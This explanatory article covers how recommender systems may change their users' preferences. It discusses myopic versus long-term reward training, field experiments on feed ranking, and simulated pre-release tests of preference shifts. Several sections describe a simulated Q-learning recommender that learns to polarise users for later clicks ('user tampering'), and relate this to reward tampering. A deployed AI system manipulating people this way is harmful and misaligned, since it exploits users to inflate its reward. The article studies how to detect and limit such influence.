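# Limiting how far recommender systems can influence their users: simulated tests before release and short-term rewards

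## What a recommender optimises and how it can change its users

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as social media posts, videos, songs, news stories or products, for each user. Unlike a search engine, it can work without a query. Large platforms depend on recommenders because they may have millions of items but can show only a few on a screen. Engineers usually design recommenders to learn from past behaviour which items people react to, and then to show more of those.

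What people see can also change what they want. Someone who sees a lot of football over a winter may come to care about it, and the recommender is then serving a user with somewhat different preferences. Researchers have proposed two ways of limiting this influence. One is to run a recommender on simulated users before its release to predict how it would change real ones. The other is to train it only on the immediate effects of its choices, so that it cannot learn to change users to get more reward later.

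### One step of the loop

When a reader opens a news feed, the recommender uses her history (the items it has shown her and what she did with them) to choose a slate, the set of items on her screen at one moment. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual stages of this process. Candidate generation cuts the catalogue down to a few hundred or a few thousand plausible items. Ranking scores each one, typically by how likely the user is to react to it. Re-ranking then compares the top items with one another, for instance to avoid showing five stories on the same subject.

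The social network X has published much of its code, so outsiders can see how it scores posts. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced the 2025 release and found that the system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts per visit. For each post, a model predicts the probabilities of 15 kinds of reaction, such as a like, a reply or a repost, and the base score is their weighted sum. The weights determine which reactions the system optimises for, but the release set all 30 weights in the code to a default of zero instead of showing the values X uses. X published ranking weights in August 2026. According to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), these lowered the weight on a reply from 13.5 to 5.0. A company can thus change what its recommender optimises for by editing one number, without changing the prediction model.

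The reader skips two stories about politics, then opens one about a cup final and reads it to the end. The platform logs the click and the reading time. Measured reactions like these are called engagement, which Stray and colleagues define as behaviour arising in normal use that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or somebody else. The correlation is an assumption, and they stress that it will not always hold.

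The platform adds the reader's click to her history, which the recommender uses to choose her next slate. Less often, the platform retrains the model on the logs of all its users. The reader, who has just enjoyed a match report, may also be slightly more inclined to open another.

### Policy, reward and discount factor

A recommender's policy is the rule it uses to turn a user's history into the next slate. Training adjusts the policy to raise the reward, a number the designers compute from logged engagement. For example, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) used music streaming records in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*. Their reward for a recommended track is 1 if the listener likes it, plus one tenth of the share of the track that the listener plays. A track that the listener likes and plays to the end earns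 1.1, while one that the listener abandons halfway without liking earns 0.05.

Such a reward does not measure changes in the listener. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that a system could completely overwrite someone's preferences and still perform well by the usual measures, as long as the person stayed engaged.

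Rewards arrive one after another, and designers have to decide how far ahead to count them. They do so with a discount factor, written γ, a number from 0 to 1 that shrinks each reward according to its distance in the future. In the formulation that Afsar, Crump and Far (2021) survey in *Reinforcement learning based recommender systems*, the system tries to maximise the expected value of

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

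where r₀ is the reward for the present choice, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. With γ = 0 everything after r₀ drops out, and the training is myopic. Matveev and colleagues set γ to 0.9, so a like that comes ten tracks later still counts for about 35 per cent of its face value.

### Three ways to learn from the same log

The simplest use of a log is to predict the next click. A model estimates how likely the user is to react to each item, in effect from how similar people reacted to similar posts (*Recommended Selves*, 2026). The model only makes predictions, and a separate rule turns them into a slate, usually by putting the highest-scoring items on top.

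A contextual bandit learns which item to show a given user now for the highest immediate reward. *Edge-Compatible Reinforcement Learning for Recommendations* (2021) defines bandits as decision problems that last a single step. The mathematics treats the next user, or the same user tomorrow, as independent of what the system chose today. This is often false for real users. The feed can still change them, but the calculation leaves that change out.

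Reinforcement learning does not make this assumption. It treats recommendation as a sequence of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next, and credits each choice with the discounted rewards that follow it, over a session or longer.

Matveev and colleagues compared three training methods for a music recommender, using the same starting model and equal data, training time and computing power. The first version learned to predict the next track that the old system had recommended, regardless of the listener's reaction. The second learned only from tracks that the listener had liked or played in full. Like a bandit, though not strictly one, it was trained only on immediate reactions. The third used reinforcement learning over the session. The estimated rewards per session were 0.605, 0.618 and 0.631 respectively, against 0.586 for the recommender that had produced the logs.

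Reinforcement learning did about 2 per cent better than the next-best method. That estimate combines real logs with a learned model of how listeners react, and when the researchers used the learned model alone, the two scores were almost equal (0.5395 against 0.5384). They tested everything offline, so no listener heard the new recommendations. The experiment is some evidence that counting later rewards changes what a recommender learns, but not that anyone's taste changed, since a session is short and the gain could come simply from putting tracks in a better order.

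A recommender can be trained for long-term engagement without reinforcement learning. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes a method used at Pinterest, the image-sharing platform. For each recommended image, the method adds up the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow it in the session, giving less weight to later ones. An ordinary ranking model then learns to predict this total alongside its other targets. The method also works with reinforcement learning, and Pinterest has deployed it in its home feed, related images, search and notifications.

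A plain predictor can therefore give recommendations long-term credit if its designers include later engagement in the quantity it predicts. Determining whether a system's training is myopic requires checking what its reward includes, because the algorithm's name is not enough to tell.

### What "preference" means here

In research on recommenders, "preference" has a narrower meaning than in everyday speech. Carroll and colleagues model a user's preferences at a given time as a list of numbers that assigns a value to every possible item. The reader of the news feed might value a typical sport story at 0.4 and a typical politics story at 0.8. If her value for sport is 0.7 two months later, that change is a preference shift.

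Nobody can observe these numbers, so researchers infer them from what people pick. To do this, they assume a choice model, which is a rule that links a user's current preferences to the item chosen from a slate. A common rule is that people are more likely to pick items they value more. If the rule is wrong, the inferred preferences may be wrong too.

Even with the right rule, the definition leaves out a good deal. Carroll and colleagues concede that what they call preferences is "a latent for instantaneous behavior", a hidden quantity that accounts for what someone does at the moment, and that it is poorly suited to capturing long-term preferences. Suppose the reader has resolved to spend less time on sport and follow the city budget instead, but still opens a match report every evening. By this definition she has a strong preference for sport. Her considered judgement about what she ought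 to read affects the measured preference only if it changes what she clicks.

Stray and colleagues list several reasons why users' behaviour differs from their underlying preferences, including cognitive biases, missing information, coercion and lowered expectations. Some platforms ask users directly. Facebook has asked whether a given post was worth the user's time, and YouTube runs satisfaction surveys. Because surveys reach only a small fraction of users, companies commonly train a model to predict from behaviour how everyone else would have answered, so these estimates again depend largely on behaviour.

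A measured preference shift is a change in what a person chooses. She may welcome that change. The measurement may miss other important changes, such as a new false belief that does not affect her clicks.

### Influence, incentive and what a system can learn

Discussions of recommenders often conflate three claims: that a system changes its users, that changing them would raise its score, and that it can learn this through training. A news feed that makes a reader keener on sport illustrates the difference.

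If the reader's interest in sport grows because of what the feed shows her, the feed has influenced her, whether or not the system has a goal. Even a feed that chose its stories at random could have this effect, and Carroll and colleagues assume that every policy will influence preferences to some degree.

A system's incentives depend on how people score it. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) consider a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. Its score would rise if it made better predictions or if its users changed in ways that made them easier to predict. They define a system as having an incentive for a behaviour to the extent that the behaviour would raise its score, whether or not the system ever acts on that incentive.

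Some invented figures show how an incentive can appear while the reader and the feed's effect on her stay exactly the same. Say that she opens a politics story 30 per cent of the time and a sport story 25 per cent of the time, and that one sport story today raises her chance of opening another tomorrow to 40 per cent. If only today's click counts, politics wins by 0.30 to 0.25. Now count two days, with γ = 0.9. Politics on both days yields 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.57, while sport on both days yields 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.61. The longer count creates an incentive to make her keener on sport. (Whether that deserves the name of manipulation is a further question, and a disputed one.)

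A recommender can also influence a user without any such incentive. Suppose she opens sport stories 35 per cent of the time from the start. A feed that counts only today's click will then show her sport, because that is what she is most likely to click on today, and she will still grow keener on it. Krueger and colleagues note in a footnote that removing the incentive for a behaviour does not prohibit the behaviour, which may still occur by accident. Removing the incentive also gives the system no reason to keep people as they are. They regard this as often an advantage, because good arguments and new evidence also change people's preferences, and a recommender should not work against that.

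The feed can learn that showing sport today leads to more clicks tomorrow only if its training credits today's slate with tomorrow's click. The logs must also include readers who got the sport story and comparable readers who did not, and the effect must be large enough to stand out from the noise. If any of these conditions fails, the system will behave as though the incentive did not exist, even if it does. For example, Pinterest wants people to come back, but Wang and colleagues found return visits hard to train on directly because they are rare, come late and can only partly be traced to any one recommendation. They used signals from within the session instead.

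A recommender can learn to change a reader without understanding her. If slates of recommendations of a certain kind tend to precede more clicks, training makes the system more likely to show them, even if it has no concept of a reader becoming "keener on sport".

A test on simulated users measures influence by comparing the preferences people would have under different policies, and it need not establish why they differ. Such a test could catch the accidental case, the reader who started at 35 per cent, if the simulated readers change as real ones do. Myopic training targets the incentive to influence users and what the system can learn. Because the reward excludes tomorrow's click, training does not directly favour a slate for its effect on the reader. If the platform still judges its feeds by a month of engagement, though, the incentive remains at the platform level, and it is hidden from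 the model only as long as nothing in the training process reacts to the monthly figures. Myopic training does not prevent the accidental case, because sport was already the best choice for today.

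## Why long-term training could teach a recommender to manipulate

The best-known argument that recommenders will learn to manipulate people comes from *Human Compatible* (2019), a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He writes that social media algorithms are typically designed to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on the items shown. Russell thinks changing what people like achieves this better than showing them what they already like: "The solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable." He says people with extreme political views tend to click more predictably, and he blames this process for, among other things, a resurgence of fascism. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a blog post that quotes the passage, accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave this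 way but questions whether any system does so now.

The argument is easier to test as four premises:

1. What a feed shows people can change what they want or believe.
2. Some users bring in more clicks than others, and a feed can turn people into users of that kind.
3. Long-term training credits a recommender with the extra clicks that a changed user makes later.
4. A capable enough learner will find out which recommendations change users in this way.

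If all four hold, a recommender with long-term training will learn to change people to increase engagement. The passage mentions only click-through, not long-term training, but the argument needs long-term training because myopic training does not reward a change for the engagement it brings later. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) accordingly read Russell's concern as one about reinforcement learning.

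### Whether feeds change people

In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid active US users of X to spend seven weeks on one of two randomly assigned feeds (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). One was the "For you" feed, which X's algorithm selects and orders, and the other was the "Following" feed, which showed posts from accounts the user followed, newest first. The final survey had 4,965 respondents.

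About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed before the study. Among them, people who switched to the algorithmic feed moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on a combined index of views about policy and current news (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). For example, 25.2 per cent of them called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, against 19.6 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. They also used X more.

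Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on views. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this asymmetry partly to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed users more posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow those activists, whose posts then stayed in their feeds after the switch to chronological order. This may also explain why an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election found no political effect from replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. The asymmetry on X might also arise because the two groups had originally chosen their feeds, so they may differ in ways the researchers could not observe. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or their affective polarisation (hostility towards supporters of the opposing party).

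Other researchers have changed that hostility by moving posts up or down. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a browser extension to rearrange the X feeds of 1,256 Americans during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. After three days with unchanged feeds, the extension spent a week either moving such posts down or adding more of them, while control groups kept their ordinary feeds. People who saw fewer of the posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale (interval 0.15 to 4.06), and people who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). The final survey came a day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the change lasted. The study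 appeared in *Science* in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, which reports a main effect of about two degrees in either direction.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a longer experiment with 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit over six months around the same election. They randomly assigned people to the platforms' normal ranking or to one of five alternatives. Two alternatives promoted posts showing qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of them also demoted insults and outrage. Another added news stories from credible outlets, and the remaining two replaced political posts with ones chosen to appeal across party lines or to challenge stereotypes.

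Taken together, the five alternatives lowered an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees. That gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over recent decades, so the reduction equals about two and a half years of growth. The researchers found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. But their extension worked only on desktop computers, so people still saw the usual feeds on their phones.

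Experiments with video recommendations have found smaller effects. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a copy of the YouTube interface and filled it with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage. Their four experiments had 8,883 participants. In three of them, people chose up to five videos in a row and watched for 23 minutes on average. After each video, one group got two recommendations from each side of the issue. The other group got three from the same side as the video they had just watched and one from the opposite side.

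The slanted lists changed what people watched. Liberals' choices were 6 percentage points more liberal with them than with the balanced lists, and conservatives' choices were 12 points less liberal. Attitudes barely moved. The only significant shifts in policy views were 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, both in the same experiment. In the fourth experiment the researchers assigned people fixed sequences of videos, some of them increasingly extreme. They found no substantial polarising effect overall but could not rule out effects from years of viewing or in small, susceptible groups.

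Feeds can change people, though the average effects are small and vary by outcome. These averages may understate what a recommender could do if it searched for ways to change people, because each experiment applied a fixed rule to everyone in a group. A learning system could try many kinds of post on a particular user and keep showing the ones that worked.

Most of these outcomes are also political attitudes, which differ from the preferences that a recommender tries to satisfy. The closest evidence on preferences is that X's algorithm led people to follow different accounts, but some of them may have discovered accounts they would always have liked. The blog post on Russell's claim also distinguishes discovery from a change in preferences. A viewer who discovers a YouTube channel will click on its later videos even if their preferences haven't changed. The opinions of people on X shifted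 as well, so discovery is unlikely to explain everything.

### Which users bring in more clicks

A recommender rewarded for clicks gains from a user who is very likely to click on some kind of item, provided it can identify that kind. Russell's passage presents predictability as the algorithm's gain, but predictability alone is not enough, because a user who never clicks is perfectly predictable and generates no reward.

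In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, each user starts with a given chance of clicking on a post from each of three sources, one left-wing, one centrist and one right-wing. The last column below, calculated from these chances, gives the expected number of clicks from showing a user 30 posts from her favourite source if her preferences stay the same.

| Simulated user | Left | Centre | Right | Expected clicks from 30 posts |
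|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 12 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 9 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 12 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 9 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 12 |

The centrist brings the recommender exactly as much reward as the strong partisans do. In this example, an extreme user brings more reward than a moderate one only because her favourite source appeals to her more strongly, and a passion for gardening would raise the reward just as much.

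It is unclear whether real platforms profit from political hostility. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Adding or removing the hostile posts had no measurable effect on time spent, reposts or likes. But when Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) hid toxic content from randomly chosen users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks, those users spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements. The effect of changing a feed can also differ by platform. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the alternative rankings reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but raised it by 0.32 minutes on X.

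All of these figures describe how people react to a different mix of posts. Russell's argument depends on whether a person whose views have changed then clicks more than she otherwise would have, which is harder to measure.

### From a recommendation to a later reward

Suppose that some changes in users do lead to higher rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans use a causal influence diagram to work out whether a training method rewards a recommender for causing those changes. In this graph, squares stand for decisions, diamonds for rewards and circles for other relevant factors. A solid arrow from one item to another means that the second depends on the first. A dashed arrow from an item to a decision means that the system has information about that item when it decides.

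The simplest diagram of a feed contains the system's record of the user (what it has shown her and what she clicked on), its next recommendation, the updated record and the reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that this omits the user's real interests, which the system cannot see. For example, two students, Alice and Bob, might click on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she is interested in politics and Bob because his friends are in the cover photos. The system's records of the two would be identical, but Alice would be more likely to open an article about federal politics next. The diagram therefore needs a circle for the user's real interests. It also needs an arrow from each recommendation to the user's later interests, since what people read can change what they care about.

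With those additions, a recommendation can affect reward by two routes. In the intended one, the system shows an article, the user clicks on it, and the system collects the reward. The other goes through the user:

recommendation now → the user's later interests → her later clicks → later reward

In the paper's notation, this path is Aₓ → θₓ₊₁ → Sₓ₊₂ → Rₓ₊₁, where A is the recommendation, θ the user's hidden interests, S the system's record and R the reward. In the theory, anything on a path from a decision to a reward has an instrumental control incentive, which means that the decision could change the expected reward by changing that thing. The system has an instrumental goal when it can also bring about a particular change that would raise its reward. "Goal" here describes how actions and rewards are connected, so a system can have one without wanting anything.

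The diagram also shows why the choice between myopic and long-term training matters. A recommendation at step x can change the user's interests only from step x+1 onwards, so the path through her interests leads to Rₓ₊₁ and later rewards, but not to Rₓ. Myopic training counts only Rₓ, while long-term training counts the later rewards too.

However, the arrows do not show how large the effects are. The arrow from recommendations to interests would look the same whether a month of posts changed a reader's interests a lot or hardly at all. The field experiments justify drawing that arrow, but the diagram cannot show whether a recommender would get more reward by changing people's interests than by giving them what they already like.

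### Tampering that is learnable and tampering that is exploited

Kasirzadeh and Evans call the path through the user "user tampering". They give it two definitions because a system may have the opportunity to tamper without doing so.

Tampering is *learnable* for a recommender if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect the user's hidden interests at some point. Such a goal can exist before the system has learned anything, as can an incentive in Krueger and colleagues' sense.

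A recommender *exploits* tampering if, in at least one situation, its learned policy chooses a different item from the one it would have chosen after the same training in a world identical to ours except that recommendations don't affect people's later preferences. For example, a news feed exploits tampering if it shows a reader sport but would have shown her politics had it been trained in that other world, where seeing sport couldn't make her keener on it.

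The comparison is easy to make in a simulation, where a programmer can remove the system's effect on users and train again, but it can't be made with real users. The definition is also broader than its name suggests. It sets no minimum size for the effect, and it covers a feed that introduces someone to a sport she comes to love, if the later clicks are the reason for the introduction. It could even cover some myopic systems. A system that adapts to users after its feed has changed their tastes may recommend different things than it would have if their tastes had stayed the same, even though it gained nothing from changing them. To show that a system is pursuing such changes, one would also have to show that the later reward explains the difference.

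Researchers had already studied a similar problem called reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with how its results are scored. For instance, if an agent has to learn its designers' values from experience, and its actions can distort what it learns, it may score well by reaching a convenient conclusion about those values. Changing a user may look like another case of reward tampering, since the user's reactions decide whether a recommendation earns a reward.

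Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that manipulating users is a different problem from tampering with the scoring rule. In a feed, the rule stays fixed, with one point for a click and none for a skipped post. The user is part of the environment, and changing her changes how likely she is to click each recommendation. They call this transition tampering, after the transition probabilities that describe how an environment responds to actions.

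The distinction matters because several remedies for reward tampering do not apply to recommenders. They assume that the hidden quantity the agent might tamper with has no effect on what the agent observes next. In a recommender, the hidden quantity is the user's interests, which affect whether she clicks, and the system observes her clicks. If clicks revealed nothing about her interests, the system could not learn what to recommend.

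In principle, designers could model a user's preferences at the outset and reward each recommendation by how much engagement that original model predicts, whatever the user actually does. The system would then get no extra reward for changing her preferences. But if she became interested in politics for her own reasons, the system would still show her very little of it, and it has no simple way to distinguish that change from one the feed caused.

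### A simulated recommender that polarises its users

To test whether a learner would use tampering when it could, Kasirzadeh and Evans built a small simulated feed. In each episode the recommender makes 30 recommendations to one of the five users in the table, each from the left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Each click gives a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.999, so a click at the end counts almost as much as one at the start. The recommender's only inputs are how many posts it has shown from each source and how many of those the user has clicked on, which do not include which user it has.

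The researchers added one rule for how recommendations change people. When a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, her chance of clicking on left-wing posts tends to rise, and the reverse holds for right-wing users. They based the rule on studies in which people who saw a lot of content from the opposing side became more polarised, and they describe it as greatly simplified. The paper's main text caps the raised chance at 0.75, but the formula in its appendix caps it at 1.0.

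A simplified example, which ignores the centrist source, shows what a recommender could gain from this rule. Suppose a user clicks on left-wing posts at a rate of 0.3 and on right-wing posts at a rate of 0.1. Showing her 30 left-wing posts would yield an expected 30 × 0.3 = 9 clicks. If ten right-wing posts would raise her left-wing click rate to the limit of 0.75, showing her those first and then 20 left-wing posts would yield an expected 10 × 0.1 = 1 click plus 20 × 0.75 = 15 clicks, or 16 in total. The second sequence yields two fewer clicks over the first ten posts but nine more over the last 20.

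The result depends on how much weight the training gives to later rewards. With the discount factor of 0.999, the totals are 15.7 for the polarising plan and 8.9 for the plain one. At 0.9 the two plans are almost level, at 2.95 and 2.87. At 0.8 the polarising plan is worse, at 0.84 against 1.50. Some long-term training therefore discounts later rewards too heavily to favour this polarising plan. The result also depends on the user being very easy to influence. Each of the ten posts would have to raise her left-wing click rate by nearly 10 per cent. No field experiment has found people changing nearly that fast, though none measured click rates in this way.

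Kasirzadeh and Evans trained their recommender with Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the total future reward from each available choice in each situation and corrects the estimate after every step. Recommenders in industry more often use a version with deep neural networks. The researchers say they chose the simpler version because it provably converges on the policy that earns the most reward, while a deep network might settle on a harmless policy that earns a good reward and never find one that earns more by tampering.

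They then ran the trained recommender for 10,000 episodes with each of the five users. With left-wing users, it showed mostly centrist and left-wing posts for roughly the first quarter of an episode, and their reactions revealed what kind of user each one was. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing posts, which these users seldom clicked on but which made them more partisan. In the second half it showed mostly left-wing posts, which they now clicked on more often. Right-wing users got the same sequence with the sides reversed. Retraining produced much the same policy, and the system used the same three phases on four users it had not been trained on.

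The centrist was the exception. No rule in the simulation let posts change a centrist, and the recommender showed her what she liked from the start. This is good evidence that the system had learned to respond to the effect posts had on users. A recommender that mixed in opposing posts for another reason, such as variety, would presumably have shown them to the centrist too.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested a crude recommender, and its performance makes their result harder to interpret. It picks sources at random for the first ten posts, then sticks with whichever source has had the highest click rate so far. It was not designed to polarise anyone, yet it earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans take this as a further reason for concern, because training led to the harmful policy even though a safer one of about equal value existed. It also means that tampering gained the recommender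 little over a simple alternative, even in a simulation designed to make tampering possible. The comparison is imperfect because ten random posts include about three from the opposing side on average, so the crude recommender also polarised its partisan users a little and got some of its clicks that way.

The researchers built the polarising effect into the simulation, so the experiment cannot show that real people respond this way. Piccardi and colleagues note that one earlier field experiment with content from the opposing party found a decrease in polarisation, while another found an increase. The simulation does support a limited form of the fourth premise. If a small, stable environment contains a way to gain clicks by changing people, a learner with enough practice will find it without anyone describing it.

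### Whether a deployed system could learn this

Real platforms make the learning problem much harder. The blog post on Russell's claim argues that changing people is difficult, so any gain from it would be lost in the noise and in the much larger gain from showing people what they already like. The field experiments give this objection some weight, because researchers needed thousands of participants, random assignment and purpose-built surveys to detect shifts of a few hundredths or a tenth of a standard deviation. A recommender has no such surveys and has to find the effect in clicks that come days or weeks later, after the user has seen hundreds of other posts.

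However, a large platform has far more data than any of these studies, and its recommender only needs to detect which recommendations tend to precede more engagement, not measure attitudes. Kasirzadeh and Evans concede that their simulation is highly abstract and that little can be concluded from it about how tampering would appear in practice. They suggest repeating it with more sources, longer episodes, deep Q-learning and users whose interests also change for reasons outside the feed.

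None of the field experiments shows a deployed system learning to manipulate its users. In the studies by Piccardi and colleagues and by Stray, Baker and colleagues, the researchers chose which posts to move, and Liu and colleagues set the slant of the recommendations, so any changes in users resulted from the researchers' choices. Gauthier and colleagues did study X's own algorithm, but they measured what it promoted and how users responded, without testing why training had favoured those posts. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. An algorithm that selected posts only for the immediate reactions they were likely to get could have produced the same shift in opinion.

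Evidence of deliberate tampering would have to look more like the second quarter of the simulated episodes, with a feed repeatedly showing people posts they were predicted to ignore, because those posts led to more clicks later. Even that pattern would be ambiguous, since recommenders also show unpromising items to test whether someone likes them. A platform could investigate by training a second version of its recommender that isn't rewarded for later engagement, and checking whether those posts disappeared and whether the people who had seen them had changed. Outsiders can't run this test because they can't retrain the recommender, although a browser extension can show them which posts reach a user.

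## How a simulated test predicts changes in users' preferences

Kasirzadeh and Evans chose the rule for how posts change the people in their simulation. A platform that wants to predict how a new recommender would affect its own users needs a rule that fits those users. Carroll and colleagues propose learning that rule from the platform's logs, then running the new recommender on simulated users who follow it, before real users see its recommendations. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) similarly distinguishes between researchers who start from existing models of how opinions change and those who learn from data how preferences change.

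### Working back from choices to preferences

The logs contain the slates people saw and the items they picked. They don't contain preferences, so Carroll and colleagues infer these through a choice model. They use the conditional logit model, in which the probability that a user picks item x from slate s is

P(x | s, u) = exp(β x·u) / Σ exp(β y·u)

where the sum runs over every item y in the slate. Here u stands for the user's preferences, x·u is the value she puts on item x, and β sets how consistently she picks what she values most. Suppose a reader values a politics story at 0.8 and a sport story at 0.4, and her slate has one of each. With β = 0 she picks at random. With β = 2 she picks politics 69 per cent of the time, and with β = 10, 98 per cent.

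The next step is to train a sequence model, a neural network that takes in a user's slates and choices in order. Its output is a belief about her preferences at the next step, meaning a set of probabilities over what they might be. The choice model turns this belief into a prediction about the next slate:

P(next choice is x) = Σ P(x | next slate, u) × P(u | history so far)

with the sum over all possible preferences u. Training adjusts the network until it gives high probability to the items that people really picked. At no point does anyone tell it what a user's preferences were.

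The method needs the choice model because many combinations of preferences and ways of choosing can produce the same clicks. Some algorithms estimate both at once, but Carroll and colleagues note that the standard one assumes that the hidden state changes linearly and has a known number of dimensions. They expect neither assumption to hold for real people. Even with the choice model fixed, two different beliefs about preferences can predict exactly the same choices, in which case the log provides no evidence for one over the other. Carroll and colleagues did not find this to be a problem in their experiments, which they attribute to the restricted form their network uses to represent beliefs.

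### Two rounds with one simulated reader

A platform can use the trained network to simulate what happens next under a recommender it has never used. In this example with invented figures, β is 2 and the reader can be only one of two types. A politics type values politics at 0.8 and sport at 0.4, and a sport type does the reverse. The network uses her real history to calculate a 30 per cent chance that she is now a sport type.

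In the first round, the new recommender uses her history to pick a slate of two sport stories and one politics story. A politics type would choose sport from this slate 47 per cent of the time and a sport type 82 per cent, so the overall chance that she chooses sport is 58 per cent. The program draws a choice at random with these odds and gets sport. It adds the slate and the choice to her history as if they had really happened.

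In the second round, the network takes in the longer history and gives a 50 per cent chance that she is a sport type. The recommender picks another slate, say with the same mix, and the chance that she chooses sport is now 65 per cent. This time the draw comes out as politics. The program adds that choice to the history and continues for as many rounds as the forecast requires. It then goes back to her real history and repeats the simulation with new draws.

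One run is not very informative, because the network's belief can change for two reasons. Her choice of a sport story is evidence that she was a sport type all along, and reading the story may also have changed her. Averaging over many runs separates the two effects. The table compares the network's belief after the first round with what it would be if the choice were only evidence of her existing type.

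| First simulated choice | Chance of this choice | Sport type, if reading changes nobody | Sport type, network's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 58% | 43% | 50% |
| Politics | 42% | 13% | 17% |
| Average | | 30% | 36% |

If reading didn't change anyone's preferences, the average would stay at its starting 30 per cent, because the sport and politics draws cancel out. The rise to 36 per cent is therefore the predicted preference shift, provided the network's probabilities are accurate. The platform repeats this calculation for all its users and adds up the results to predict how the whole population's preferences would shift.

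The forecast starts from users' current preferences, after years of using earlier recommenders. If those recommenders have already pushed a user's preferences to an extreme, a new one that keeps them there will seem to have no effect. Carroll and colleagues therefore also describe a version that infers a user's probable starting preferences from her later choices, then simulates how those preferences would have changed if she had used the new recommender from the start.

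### What the logs have to contain

The network can only learn how people react to the kinds of slates that past policies showed them. If those policies showed sport only to sport fans, the log has no information about how a month of football changes a politics reader's preferences, and the forecast for a policy that shows football to politics readers will be a guess. Carroll and colleagues accept that the network must generalise to histories it never saw in training. They are hopeful that it can if the data come from many different policies, which they think is likely in practice.

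Recommenders tend to produce narrow logs, which may not contain the varied data a simulated test needs. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) explains this with a model. If a platform underestimates how much a user likes a category, it shows her too little of it, and so collects little data that could correct the mistake. Temporarily changing the policy produces that data. A platform planning a simulated test therefore has a reason to vary its slates on purpose for a while beforehand, although the variation is itself an experiment on real users.

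The logs also need to include whole slates, since a click on sport is weaker evidence of a preference for sport if the slate had nothing else on it. Predicting changes in real people's preferences may take far more data than predicting changes in simulated users' preferences. Carroll and colleagues expect real preferences to change partly through people's beliefs about the world, which are harder to infer from clicks.

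### How accurate the predictions were

Nobody can observe a real person's preferences, so Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users in place of real ones, whose preferences they knew. They gave the network only the slates and the users' choices, the same data a platform would have.

Each of these users' tastes was one of 36 points spaced ten degrees apart on a circle, and most users started near 130°. At each step, users' tastes tended to move towards those the feed seemed likely to satisfy, a rule adapted from an economic theory of chosen preferences. Users with tastes near 80° and 270° also chose more consistently than others, so a recommender could gain by moving users there.

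The researchers generated 10,000 sequences of ten steps, trained the network on 7,500 of them and kept 2,500 for checking. They also computed the best possible estimates, using an "oracle" that was given the same choices as the network plus the exact rule by which users changed. On the 2,500 checking sequences, the network predicted the next preferences and choices about as well as the oracle.

That test used the same mixture of policies as the training data. To test a policy not in the logs, the researchers simulated 1,000 people using a recommender that shows content at random, and compared the result with what happened to 1,000 of the "real" users. The predicted spread of preferences over time looked similar to the true one. But this was a fairly easy case, because the random recommender always shows an even spread of all content, and the recommender in half of the logged sequences had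 done the same 80 per cent of the time. So about 5 per cent of all the sequences were exactly what the random recommender would have produced. The researchers chose the mixture to represent a platform that had used a similar policy before.

Predictions were worse for recommenders that shift users' preferences in ways the earlier ones did not. For one trained by reinforcement learning on the "real" users, the learned model estimated total engagement at 5.58, when the true figure was 7.49. The version that infers users' starting preferences also did somewhat worse here than the plain forecast.

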